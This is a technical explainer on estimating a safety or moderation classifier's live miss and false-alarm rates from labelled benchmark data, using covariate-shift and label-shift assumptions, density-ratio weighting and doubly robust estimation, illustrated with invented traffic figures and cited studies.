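# Estimating a safety classifier's live error rates from benchmark labels with doubly robust estimators

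## The error rates, the labelled benchmark and the unlabelled traffic

Companies that run chatbots, social networks or messaging services use automatic classifiers to detect harmful texts. A moderation classifier checks for content that breaks a platform's rules, such as threats or fraud. A misuse classifier checks conversations with an AI model for requests that could help someone do serious damage, for instance by making a weapon. Either kind can let a harmful text through or stop a harmless one. To learn how often each error happens, a company usually runs the classifier on a benchmark, a curated set of texts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. The error rates on the benchmark may be far from those on live traffic, the texts that the deployed classifier receives.

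Doubly robust estimation is a statistical method that uses the labelled benchmark to estimate the classifier's error rates on the unlabelled traffic. It combines a model that predicts the missing labels with weights that make the benchmark resemble the traffic. If the benchmark and the traffic differ only in their mix of texts, a large enough sample gives an estimate close to the true error rates as long as either the model or the weights are correct.

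### Scores, thresholds and flags

A classifier typically gives each text a score, and a rule turns the score into a decision. The simplest rule flags any text that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest. The social network Bluesky sends images to a commercial service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual concepts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines the published rule code, in which a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the "self-harm" label. Users then get a warning before they see the post.

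A flag can have other consequences. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, fires, the request goes to a model with weaker biological abilities, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Some systems run two classifiers in sequence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra compute but does not itself cause a refusal.

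A classifier's error rates depend on both its scores and the rule that turns them into decisions. Lowering a threshold, for example, catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) is an audit, commissioned by a software company, of a commercial text-safety service. It found that for English messages about gambling, some threshold on the service's risk scores would have separated the harmful messages from the harmless ones without error, but the service's own rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. A company that changes its decision rule therefore has to measure the error rates again.

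Two rates describe the errors. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that the classifier does not flag. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Many papers report the complements: recall, or sensitivity, is one minus the FNR, and specificity is one minus the FPR. Precision has a different denominator, since it is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Prevalence is the share of all texts that are harmful, and the flag rate is the share of all texts that the classifier flags. One identity ties four of these together:

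flag rate = prevalence × (1 − FNR) + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

A company can calculate the left-hand side from its logs. The three quantities on the right are unknown because they all depend on which texts are really harmful, and one equation is not enough to determine all three.

Precision misleads people most often, because it depends so heavily on prevalence. On Tuzhykov's English test set for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), where half the messages were harmful, 95.7% of flags were correct. With the same recall of 92.5% and FPR of 4.3%, only about 18% of flags would be correct in traffic where 1% of messages are harmful. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that both error rates stay the same on live traffic, and they change too.

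### Two data sets

The benchmark supplies texts labelled according to a written policy, which can make fine distinctions. Under Tuzhykov's policy, a victim's account of an ongoing scam counts as harmful, because a moderator should step in, while an account of one that is over counts as harmless. Benchmark builders also choose their texts with a purpose. Tuzhykov's set holds 2,332 synthetic messages, about half of them harmful, and most of the harmless ones share the topic and vocabulary of the harmful ones. Only 99 are unrelated everyday messages. The service flagged none of those, but it flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages that copied a harmful one with the harmful element removed. A set like this is good for finding a classifier's weak points, but its overall FPR is an average over a mix of texts that Tuzhykov chose.

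For each text in live traffic, the company has the content and the classifier's verdict but no label. Software can compute features from the content to describe the text for the estimator, such as its topic, the classifier's score, or an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together). The traffic also keeps changing. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared real prompts from a collection of a million chatbot queries and found clear differences over time and between groups of users, with the largest differences between regions.

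Medical statisticians know the same arrangement well. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, consider a diagnostic model that several studies have tested on patients with known outcomes, and a target population whose characteristics are on record but whose outcomes are not. Their application is lung cancer screening. Write X for the features, Y = 1 for a harmful text and Y = 0 for a harmless one. The benchmark then contains pairs of X and Y, the traffic contains X alone, and the two targets are

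FNR = P(not flagged | Y = 1, live traffic)

FPR = P(flagged | Y = 0, live traffic)

### Why the traffic has so few labels

The obvious remedy, having people label a sample of the traffic, is often unavailable because they aren't allowed to read it. For business customers who would otherwise have had nothing stored, Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, but by default no employee can read them. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, human review goes through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. Reviewers who see mainly flagged texts can estimate precision but learn almost nothing about harm that went unflagged. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is stricter. Except for suspected images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI's staff do not see customers' content even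 when a system flags it, and receive only a signal about the type of activity. Software still processes all these texts, so a company could in principle record features of texts that nobody may label, if its agreements with customers allow it.

Even when people may read the texts, harmful ones can be so rare that the miss rate is hard to estimate. Singh and colleagues labelled two samples from Bluesky's public stream, because precision and recall need different samples. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, they judged 83.7% harmful. Of 1,000 posts drawn at random, they judged 27 harmful, and Bluesky's system had caught 6 of those. The 78% miss rate is therefore based on only 27 posts, although two people read all 1,000 and a third settled their disagreements.

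Some judgements also need a specialist. Vaccine makers grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on toxic components of snake venom, so a layperson may not be able to tell a dangerous request from routine laboratory work. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check whether pictures from its image generator could help a novice make dangerous substances, according to the company's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

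Human labelling costs money and is so slow that platforms have historically measured prevalence only occasionally, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which reports from the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Language models label far more cheaply, but when violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can account for much of what they flag. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, about half of the items it flags are harmless.

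### The example traffic

An invented data set illustrates the difference between the two sets of rates. Suppose a company's texts come in three kinds. Ordinary texts are about homework, recipes or computer code. Sensitive texts touch on drugs, illness, weapons or security. Overt texts look harmful, and most of them are, though some come from novelists or people quoting the news. The company's benchmark has 5,000 labelled texts and leans heavily towards sensitive and overt ones.

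| Kind of text | Share of live traffic | Benchmark texts | Harmful texts, within the kind | Share of harmful texts missed | Share of harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 1,000 | 0.05% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Sensitive | 1.8% | 2,000 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Overt | 0.2% | 2,000 | 80% | 5% | 50% |

Within each kind of text, the chance of harm and the classifier's behaviour are the same in the benchmark as in the traffic. Only the mix of kinds differs, which is a simple case of covariate shift. Multiplying out gives expected numbers of texts, so some are fractions.

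| Kind of text | Benchmark: harmful (missed) | Benchmark: harmless (flagged) | Per million live texts: harmful (missed) | Per million live texts: harmless (flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 (0.45) | 999.5 (1) | 490 (441) | 979,510 (980) |
| Sensitive | 100 (40) | 1,900 (95) | 900 (360) | 17,100 (855) |
| Overt | 1,600 (80) | 400 (200) | 1,600 (80) | 400 (200) |
| All | 1,700.5 (120.45) | 3,299.5 (296) | 2,990 (881) | 997,010 (2,035) |

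On the benchmark, the FNR is 120.45 / 1,700.5, or 7.1%, and the FPR is 296 / 3,299.5, or 9.0%. On the traffic, the FNR is 881 / 2,990, or 29.5%, and the FPR is 2,035 / 997,010, or 0.20%. Harmful texts make up 0.30% of the traffic and 34% of the benchmark. In every million texts of traffic, the classifier flags 2,109 harmful and 2,035 harmless texts, a flag rate of 0.41%, so about half of its flags are correct.

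The benchmark thus understates the share of harmful texts missed by a factor of four and overstates the share of harmless texts flagged by a factor of more than forty. As the row for overt texts shows, a million live texts contain 2,000 of them, exactly as many as the benchmark, and the classifier makes the same errors on them. The texts that the traffic adds are all sensitive or ordinary. About 1,290 of them are harmful, and the classifier misses 59% of these because harm in quiet wording is hard to spot. Some 994,000 are harmless, and it flags only 0.17% of these because texts such as recipes are easy to recognise as harmless. Since the added harmful texts are harder to classify than the benchmark's and the added harmless ones are easier, the FNR rises and the FPR falls.

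Of the 881 harmful texts that the classifier misses in the traffic, 441, or half, are ordinary texts. The expected number of harmful ordinary texts in the benchmark is 0.5.

The company can use its flag rate alone to put an upper limit on the FPR. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, and nearly all texts are harmless, so the FPR on the traffic cannot be much above 0.41%. This rules out the benchmark's 9.0% for the traffic without labelling any live texts. The same reasoning applies to published figures. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If misuse is rare, the share of harmless sessions interrupted cannot be much more than 5%.

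The flag rate puts no such limit on the FNR. The flag rate would still be 0.41% if 1% of the company's traffic were harmful, every flag were correct and the classifier missed 59% of the harmful traffic.

### The same pattern in real data

Error rates moved in these two directions on Bluesky posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, hand-labelled 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were harmful, and 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own system had already labelled, of which 83.7% were harmful. They gave the language model Llama 4 Bluesky's policy and had it judge both sets. It missed 4% of the harmful posts in the already-labelled set and 17% in the random set. Its flag rates and precision imply that it flagged roughly 70% of the harmless posts in the already-labelled set and about 5% in the random set. The fall in the FPR is clear, but the rise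 in the FNR is less certain because the random set had only 27 harmful posts, so one more or one fewer miss changes the rate by about four percentage points.

Developers know that their test sets differ from their traffic. To test the filters around ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images that break its rules, and it warns in the system card that the resulting numbers are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". An automated grader judged 685 of 3,112 generated images to be violations, and the filters missed 27 of them, an FNR of 3.9%. OpenAI then ran the same prompts several times through the product's "thinking" mode, in which the model is trained to turn a bad request into a safe image. A much smaller share of the images were violations, 464 of 6,944, but the filters missed 58 of them, an FNR of 12.5%. If the violations that the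 model still produced were also subtler, the FNR would have risen because the mix of harm changed, as in the invented example, even though the prompts were the same.

The goal is to estimate what share of harmful live texts the classifier misses and what share of harmless live texts it flags. The available data are benchmark texts with features, verdicts and labels, and live texts with features and verdicts but no labels.

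## When benchmark labels say something about live traffic

Benchmark labels are informative about live traffic only if the two data sets have something in common. The company can't determine what that is from the unlabelled texts alone, so it has to make an assumption. Statisticians usually assume either covariate shift or label shift. In the example traffic, the same logs and the same 5,000 labels give an FNR of 29.5% under covariate shift and 7.1% under label shift.

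### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, harm is independent of the data source given the features:

P(Y = 1 | X, benchmark) = P(Y = 1 | X, live traffic)

Among texts with the same features, such as sensitive texts that the classifier did not flag, the share that is harmful must be the same in the benchmark as in the traffic. How common such texts are may differ between the two by any amount.

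Steingrimsson and colleagues add the condition of overlap, that any features found in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the labelled data. They prove that under these two conditions the available data are enough to work out a test's sensitivity in the target population, and therefore its FNR. Write m(X) for the chance of harm in the benchmark at features X, and let X include the classifier's verdict. With large samples,

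FNR = (sum of m(X) over unflagged live texts) / (sum of m(X) over all live texts)

In the example, 40 of the benchmark's 1,845 unflagged sensitive texts are harmful, or 2.2%. At that rate, about 360 of the 16,605 unflagged sensitive texts in every million live texts are harmful. Repeating the calculation for the other five combinations of kind and verdict gives 881 missed texts out of 2,990 harmful ones, a miss rate of 29.5%, which matches the true rate.

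Error rates can therefore differ under covariate shift, as they do in the example. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use the term "prediction error modifier" for a feature associated with larger or smaller errors, such as the kind of text here. The calculation works even if the classifier under test is inaccurate.

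### Label shift

Under label shift, prevalence differs between the data sets, but the harmful texts are the same mix in both, and so are the harmless ones:

P(X | Y, benchmark) = P(X | Y, live traffic)

Under label shift, both error rates are the same on live traffic as on the benchmark. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves this. The classifier sees only the text, so if the mix of harmful texts stays the same, it flags the same share of them, and likewise for harmless texts. The paper uses pneumonia as its running example. During an outbreak, patients with pneumonia cough just as they did before, but a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia. Label shift therefore holds, but covariate shift with cough as the only feature does not.

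Label shift suits problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift suits problems in which the features cause the label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) draws the same link. Moderation can fit either description, depending on what the policy prohibits. If it prohibits certain content, a rater derives the label from the text, which favours covariate shift. If it prohibits an intention, such as fraud, the intention produces the text, which favours label shift. A wave of fraudsters would then act like the pneumonia outbreak, making the same innocuous-looking opening message more likely to be harmful than it was a month earlier.

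Some methods for correcting automatic labels rely on something close to label shift. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a language model that grades answers as correct or incorrect. People grade a smaller calibration set, which gives the model's error rates, and a formula from epidemiology uses those rates to correct the raw share of answers judged correct. With "harmful" in place of "correct", the formula is

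prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The formula requires the chance of each verdict, given the true label, to be the same in the calibration and test sets. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied that of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%. The formula remained unbiased, but several alternatives did not, including prediction-powered inference, which adds the average gap between human and model labels in the calibration set to the model's average label on the test set.

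This support is weaker than it may seem, because the simulation gave the judge the same error rates in both data sets. The test on real data randomly split one set of users' votes from the Chatbot Arena website, so the rates could differ only by chance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of responses, or the type of prompt, could affect the judge differently in different data sets, and suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long responses. A company can't use the basic formula to estimate its live FNR and FPR, because the formula assumes they equal the rates measured on the benchmark.

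### What the unlabelled traffic can rule out

In the example, the flag rate of 0.41% is too low for the traffic to have the benchmark's FPR of 9.0%, so full label shift is false. The formula therefore gives an impossible prevalence of (0.41 − 9.0) / (100 − 7.1 − 9.0), which is about −10%. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, which is sensible for reporting. But a company should look at the raw value first, because a cut-off value of 0% would hide the contradiction.

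Lipton and colleagues suggest another check: reweight the two classes in the labelled data to match the estimated prevalence, then test whether the features look like those of the unlabelled data. The benchmark would fail this check under any weights. Ordinary texts make up 30% of its harmless texts and almost none of its harmful ones, so any blend of the two classes is at most 30% ordinary, while the traffic is 98% ordinary.

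But the FNR depends only on the harmful texts. If the mix of harmful texts is the same in both data sets, the benchmark's FNR of 7.1% is also right for the traffic, even if the harmless texts differ. We can't refute this weaker claim from the flag rate, because a prevalence of 0.2%, an FNR of 7.1% and an FPR of 0.23% would also produce a flag rate of 0.41%.

The claim is false in the example, because 94% of the harmful texts in the benchmark are overt and only 54% of those in the traffic are. The company can calculate the 94% but not the 54%. But it knows that overt texts are 0.2% of the traffic, so if 94% of the harmful live texts were overt, prevalence could be at most 0.21%. A trustworthy outside estimate of prevalence above that figure would refute the claim.

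Evidence from Twitter suggests the weaker claim often fails in practice too. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 random tweets from one day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. They then tested hate speech classifiers on these tweets and on academic datasets. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. This drop is weak evidence about label shift, because only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful and precision falls with prevalence even when error rates are constant.

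The targets of the hate are more informative. In two-thirds of the languages and countries, political hate was much more common in the random tweets than the focus of academic datasets would suggest, while religious hate was less common. Among the hateful tweets that the best classifier ranked too low to catch, political hate was over-represented in 10 of 12 cases, and religious hate was under-represented, also in 10 of 12. Classifiers thus tend to miss the kinds of hate that are rare in the datasets, as in the invented example. This evidence is indirect, because Tonneau and colleagues counted how many datasets focus on each target, rather than how many posts. Some of their samples also contain few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya).

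Covariate shift is much harder to check. The company sees a live text's features and the classifier's verdict but not whether the text is harmful, so any rate of harm among texts with those features is compatible with what it sees. If it has several benchmarks, it can at least compare how often texts with the same features are harmful in each. If two benchmarks have different rates, at least one of them must also differ from the live traffic. Matching rates would prove little, because all the benchmarks could differ from the traffic in the same way. Steingrimsson and colleagues make this point about a similar comparison between medical studies.

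### The choice of features

Whether covariate shift is plausible depends on what X contains. If X contains the full text, a rater who applies a fixed policy should give the same text the same label wherever it came from, so the label is nearly a function of X. In *HateDay*, all three annotators assigned to a tweet agreed on its label for 93.4% of tweets. The covariate shift assumption then holds almost automatically, but overlap fails because hardly any live text appears word for word in the benchmark.

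With coarse features, such as the kind of text and the verdict, overlap is easy to achieve because every live text resembles many benchmark texts, but the covariate shift assumption may fail. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) explain in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that the chance of harm at a coarse feature is an average over all the texts that share it, weighted by how common each is. If the benchmark and the traffic contain different texts within the same group, these averages can differ even when each text has the same label in both. In general, the assumption holds only if the original text can be reconstructed from the features.

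The example traffic shows how much this can matter. Each row below applies the same covariate-shift calculation with different features.

| Features | Estimated FNR on live traffic |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 91.7% |
| Verdict, and whether the text is ordinary | 34.3% |
| Verdict, and which of the three kinds the text is | 29.5% |

When the calculation uses only the classifier's verdict, it applies the harmful share of the benchmark's unflagged texts, 3.9%, to the traffic's unflagged texts, of which only 0.09% are harmful. Nearly all live texts are unflagged, so this error outweighs all the others. Merging sensitive and overt texts into one group causes a smaller error, but the estimate is still too high because overt texts make up half of that group in the benchmark and only a tenth in the traffic.

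In real data, no row is known to be correct, and a good match between the features of the two data sets does not help to find the correct one. Johansson and colleagues prove this with a small geometric example, which can be adapted to texts. Suppose texts are harmful if and only if they are about weapons. In the benchmark, all texts about weapons are long and all others are short. In the traffic, all texts about weapons are short and all others are long. Half of each data set is long and half is about weapons. A company that used length as its only feature would find perfect overlap and a perfect relation between length and harm in the benchmark, but would be wrong about every live text. Using topic alone would have worked perfectly, but without live labels the company could not tell which feature to use.

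A company therefore has to choose its features by reasoning about which ones affect the chance of harm and differ in frequency between the benchmark and the traffic. Including a feature that only identifies a message's source is worse than leaving it out. For instance, if synthetic benchmark messages share a recognisable template, including the template destroys overlap without helping to predict harm. Johansson and colleagues note that high-dimensional data often contain such information, and that overlap becomes less likely as dimensions are added.

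An embedding keeps much more of a text than its topic does, and two texts can usually be close without matching exactly. But embeddings can lose a distinction that the policy depends on. Among the harmless tweets that classifiers in *HateDay* rated most hateful, many quoted someone else's hate speech, and several would have been hateful with a few letters changed. If an embedding puts quotations next to the insults they quote, the chance that a text in that neighbourhood is harmful depends on the ratio of quotations to insults, which can easily differ between a benchmark and a platform.

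Overlap can be poor even with embeddings. Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of chatbot prompts using an embedding-based score that is close to 0 when the sets are very different. The score averaged 0.54 between periods and only 0.05 between regions. These figures describe only the mix of prompts and do not show whether a prompt with given features is equally likely to be harmful in each place.

### Curators who choose items by their label

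Random samples contain little harm, so people who build benchmarks search for harmful examples. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of real Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 31% of the texts in English hate speech datasets. Whether the covariate shift assumption holds depends on how curators reach such a high share.

One common way to build a hate speech dataset is to search for posts that contain words from a list, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes. Some of the matching posts are hateful and others are harmless. Because the search depends only on the text, it doesn't change the probability that a post is harmful given its full text, or given coarser features that record whether the post matched. But overlap fails, because hateful posts without any listed word never enter the dataset, so its labels can't be used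 to estimate how many of those posts the classifier misses.

Choosing by label is different. Suppose curators keep each harmful text they come across with probability a and each harmless one with probability b. By Bayes' rule, for texts with any given features,

odds of harm in the benchmark = (a / b) × odds of harm in the traffic

If curators choose examples by label alone, label shift holds exactly, and the benchmark's false negative rate is correct for live traffic. Covariate shift fails in this case unless curators select the same fraction of harmful and benign examples. Curators usually choose by both topic and label, and then neither assumption holds.

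Suppose the company's curators had balanced the sensitive texts, so that half of the 2,000 in the benchmark were harmful instead of 5%, while the classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless sensitive texts stayed the same. The covariate-shift calculation would now treat about 30% of the unflagged sensitive texts in the traffic as harmful, when about 2% are. It would estimate the FNR at 65.6% instead of 29.5%.

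Reweighting can correct the share of harmful texts in a benchmark if the curators recorded the rates at which they kept texts. To raise the harmful share of sensitive texts from 5% to 50%, they must have kept harmful ones at 19 times the rate of harmless ones, so counting each harmless one 19 times restores the original share. Texts written for the benchmark have no such rate, because nobody drew them from any traffic. Many of the harmless messages in Tuzhykov's set, for example, are harmful messages with the harmful element removed.

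### A new policy or new raters

A label records whether a particular policy allows a text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests image classifiers by applying 28 policies, written for settings such as medical education, journalism and family protection, to the same 265 images. Of these, 262 are allowed under some policies and prohibited under others. Song and colleagues looked for images near the boundaries of policies, so an ordinary change of policy would change the labels of a much smaller share. A similar test in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) labels the same images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranges from 0% under the loosest to 59% under the strictest.

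Text benchmarks have the same problem. If the labels come from last year's policy, the benchmark and the traffic can contain identical texts with different labels, and no choice of text features will help. A classifier's verdicts may also fail to change when the policy does. Song and colleagues scored classifiers on whether they judged an image correctly under both of a pair of policies, one that allowed it and one that prohibited it. Six existing safety classifiers scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. Their own model, which they trained on such pairs, scored 72.1.

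A policy change can therefore change the error rates without any change appearing in the logs. Suppose a new policy prohibits one in twenty of the harmless sensitive texts that the company's classifier lets through, so that about 812 more texts in every million live texts are prohibited. The classifier still lets them through, so its FNR rises from 29.5% to 44.5% while its flag rate stays at 0.41%. The company has to relabel the benchmark under the current policy before using it, which is possible because the benchmark texts are available to raters.

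New raters can have the same effect under an unchanged policy. Tonneau and colleagues gave their annotators detailed guidelines and had them practise until they agreed sufficiently. Even so, tweets that only two of the three annotators called hateful were more common among the classifiers' misses than among hateful tweets in general. A stricter or more lenient group of raters would mostly relabel such borderline texts, so it could change the FNR more than the small number of changed labels suggests.

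In Nigeria, an open-source classifier had an average precision of 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective, a widely used commercial-grade tool that did better almost everywhere else. The annotation guidelines drew partly on the definition and instructions used to label the Nigerian classifier's training data, which Tonneau and colleagues think may explain its lead.

### Missing context

Sometimes the text alone is not enough to decide the label. Tonneau and colleagues found Twitter replies that may have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the original post. Platforms also have users' histories and connections, which outside researchers do not. When someone asks a chatbot which medicines are dangerous together, the question may be harmless if it comes from a nurse but alarming if it follows a message about a relative's inheritance.

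Lipton and colleagues state that neither covariate shift nor label shift is true whenever unobserved variables affect both the text and the label. For covariate shift this is too strong. Write C for the missing context. The chance of harm given the features is then an average over contexts:

P(Y = 1 | X) = sum over C of P(Y = 1 | X, C) × P(C | X)

If the people who send a given text have the same mix of histories in the benchmark as in live traffic, the average is the same in both and the missing context does no harm. A benchmark drawn at random from last week's traffic might meet this condition. A benchmark of isolated messages written by contractors almost certainly does not, because those messages have no history.

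Adding the context to the features helps only if both data sets include it. The company could instead define harm by the text alone. Covariate shift would then be plausible again because the label would no longer depend on the context, but the FNR would cover only texts that look harmful on their own. It would not count missed requests that are dangerous only because of their context.

### Texts the classifier was trained on

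Developers often train classifiers on public datasets, and benchmarks often come from the same sources. A classifier that has learned the labels of particular texts will make few errors on those texts. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, rule this out by requiring that the data used to fit a model be independent of the data used to assess it.

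Contamination does not change any label, so the damage is easy to overlook. If the estimator used the full text as its feature, the covariate shift assumption would still hold. But a practical estimator uses coarser features, including the classifier's score or verdict, and these mean something different for a text the classifier was trained on. An unflagged benchmark text is probably harmless, because the classifier would otherwise have memorized it as harmful, but the same inference does not apply to an unflagged live text.

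Suppose the company's classifier had learned many of the benchmark's sensitive texts, so that it missed only 10% of the harmful sensitive texts in the benchmark but still missed 40% of those in live traffic. With the kind of text and the verdict as features, the calculation would give a false negative rate (FNR) of 21.4% instead of 29.5%. Better weights would not fix this, because the benchmark would no longer show how the classifier behaves on new texts of the same kind.

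*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available safety classifiers on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 percentage points, with accuracies of 56.2% and 49.7%.

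These gaps reflect both the classifiers' performance and the mix of prompts, since the public prompts include hundreds of harmless ones and all but ten of the new prompts are harmful. A classifier that rarely flags anything will therefore score lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of all the harmful prompts in the study, so there is no sign that it did worse on the new harmful ones. Qwen3Guard did do worse on them. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, a difference far larger than the new set's margin of error of about eight points.

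Contamination is only one possible cause. Young wrote the new prompts in a different style from the public ones, expecting them to be hard, and says the data are not enough to tell whether the cause is memorised prompts, the change in style or a real lack of ability. Weights could in principle correct for a difference in style, which is a difference in features, if the benchmark contained enough texts in the new style. They cannot correct for memorisation, because it is not a difference in features. A company that trains its own classifier can rule out memorisation by setting the benchmark aside before training begins, but one that buys a classifier may have to write and label new texts and keep them private.

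## Weighting the benchmark to look like the traffic

If covariate shift holds for the features the company has chosen, the benchmark misrepresents the traffic only in its proportions. It has too many overt texts and too few ordinary ones. The company can correct this by giving each benchmark text a weight and adding up weights instead of counting texts. The right weight is the density ratio, which is how much more common a text's features are in the traffic than in the benchmark:

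w(X) = P(X | live traffic) / P(X | benchmark)

In the example, ordinary texts make up 98% of the traffic and 20% of the benchmark, so each ordinary benchmark text gets a weight of 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9. A sensitive text gets 0.018 / 0.40 = 0.045, and an overt one gets 0.002 / 0.40 = 0.005.

The weighted estimator of the false-negative rate is

FNR = (sum of w(X) over unflagged harmful benchmark texts) / (sum of w(X) over all harmful benchmark texts)

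With the expected counts, the unflagged harmful texts contribute 2.2 (ordinary), 1.8 (sensitive) and 0.4 (overt), for a total of 4.4. All harmful texts contribute 14.95. Dividing the first total by the second gives 29.5%, the true miss rate. Dividing the total for flagged harmless texts by the total for all harmless texts gives the true FPR of 0.20%.

Weighting works because w(X) replaces the benchmark's proportions with the traffic's. For any quantity that depends only on the features, the weighted average over the benchmark equals the average over the traffic. Under covariate shift, the same holds for quantities that also depend on the label. The estimator requires good weights but no model of the chance of harm.

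### Estimating the ratio

With three kinds of text, the company can find the weights by counting. With embeddings of hundreds of numbers, hardly any two texts have the same one, so the company has to fit a model. It could estimate how common each set of features is in the traffic and in the benchmark, then divide the first estimate by the second. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, warn that this can be unstable and gets harder as the number of features grows.

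A better way is to pool the two data sets and train a second classifier to tell which one a text came from. Call it the source classifier, and let p(X) be its probability that a text with features X came from the benchmark. If the pool holds n_B benchmark texts and n_T live ones,

w(X) = (n_B / n_T) × (1 − p(X)) / p(X)

The odds (1 − p) / p are a ratio of counts, and the factor n_B / n_T converts them into a ratio of shares. Suppose the pool holds the 5,000 benchmark texts, of which 1,000 are ordinary, and a million live texts, of which 980,000 are ordinary. The odds for an ordinary text are then 980, and its weight is 980 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 4.9. The factor cancels in the weighted FNR because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, but it matters for an estimate of prevalence and for any estimator that adds a weighted sum to an average over the traffic.

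Morrison and colleagues favour the odds because statisticians have many established methods for estimating a probability from high-dimensional features, whereas estimating a density is hard even with a moderate number of them. The company also doesn't need to know what fraction of all its traffic the million texts represent.

The source classifier has to give accurate probabilities, not just predict the source correctly. An ordinary text in this pool has about a 0.1% chance of coming from the benchmark. If the classifier put that chance at 0.2%, it would still predict "traffic" for these texts and be right just as often, but their weight would fall from 4.9 to 2.5, and the estimated FNR would fall from 29.5% to 24.2%.

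Fitting the ratio directly avoids dividing by a small estimated probability. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, choose the function w that minimises

(average of w(X)² over the benchmark) − 2 × (average of w(X) over the traffic)

This is the Riesz loss, named after the theorem that guarantees a suitable weighting function exists. To see why its minimiser is the density ratio, write w₀ for the true ratio. The average of w over the traffic equals the average of w₀ × w over the benchmark, so with large samples the loss is the benchmark average of w² − 2w₀w. Completing the square turns this into

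(average of (w − w₀)² over the benchmark) − (average of w₀² over the benchmark)

The last term doesn't depend on w, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when w = w₀. Minimising the Riesz loss therefore also minimises the squared error of the weights, without requiring the true weights to be known. In the example, the ordinary texts' weight a contributes 0.2a² − 2 × 0.98a to the loss, which is smallest at a = 4.9.

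The calculation uses no labels, so the company can use as many live texts as it can process. The company also adds a penalty for complicated functions, as Chernozhukov and colleagues do. Without the penalty, a flexible model could lower the loss by giving enormous weights to regions where the traffic sample has texts and the benchmark has none.

Hines and Miles show that the two approaches are closely related. Training a source classifier with a standard loss such as cross-entropy also minimises a distance between the estimated ratio and the true one, though that distance is not the squared error. The choice of loss affected the quality of the weights in their simulations, so a company has reason to try more than one.

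Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the Riesz loss to chatbot conversations, compressing an embedding of each exchange to 15 dimensions. Their weights also had to correct for raters who skip items, as people may do with disturbing texts. The correct weight is the density ratio divided by the chance that a rater finishes the item. Fitting the two parts separately can give a very noisy quotient, so they fitted the whole weight at once, using only completed ratings in the loss's first average. Weighting alone still did badly in their tests, and they used the weights inside a doubly robust estimator. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) also recommends fitting the weight directly when the chance of selection can be small.

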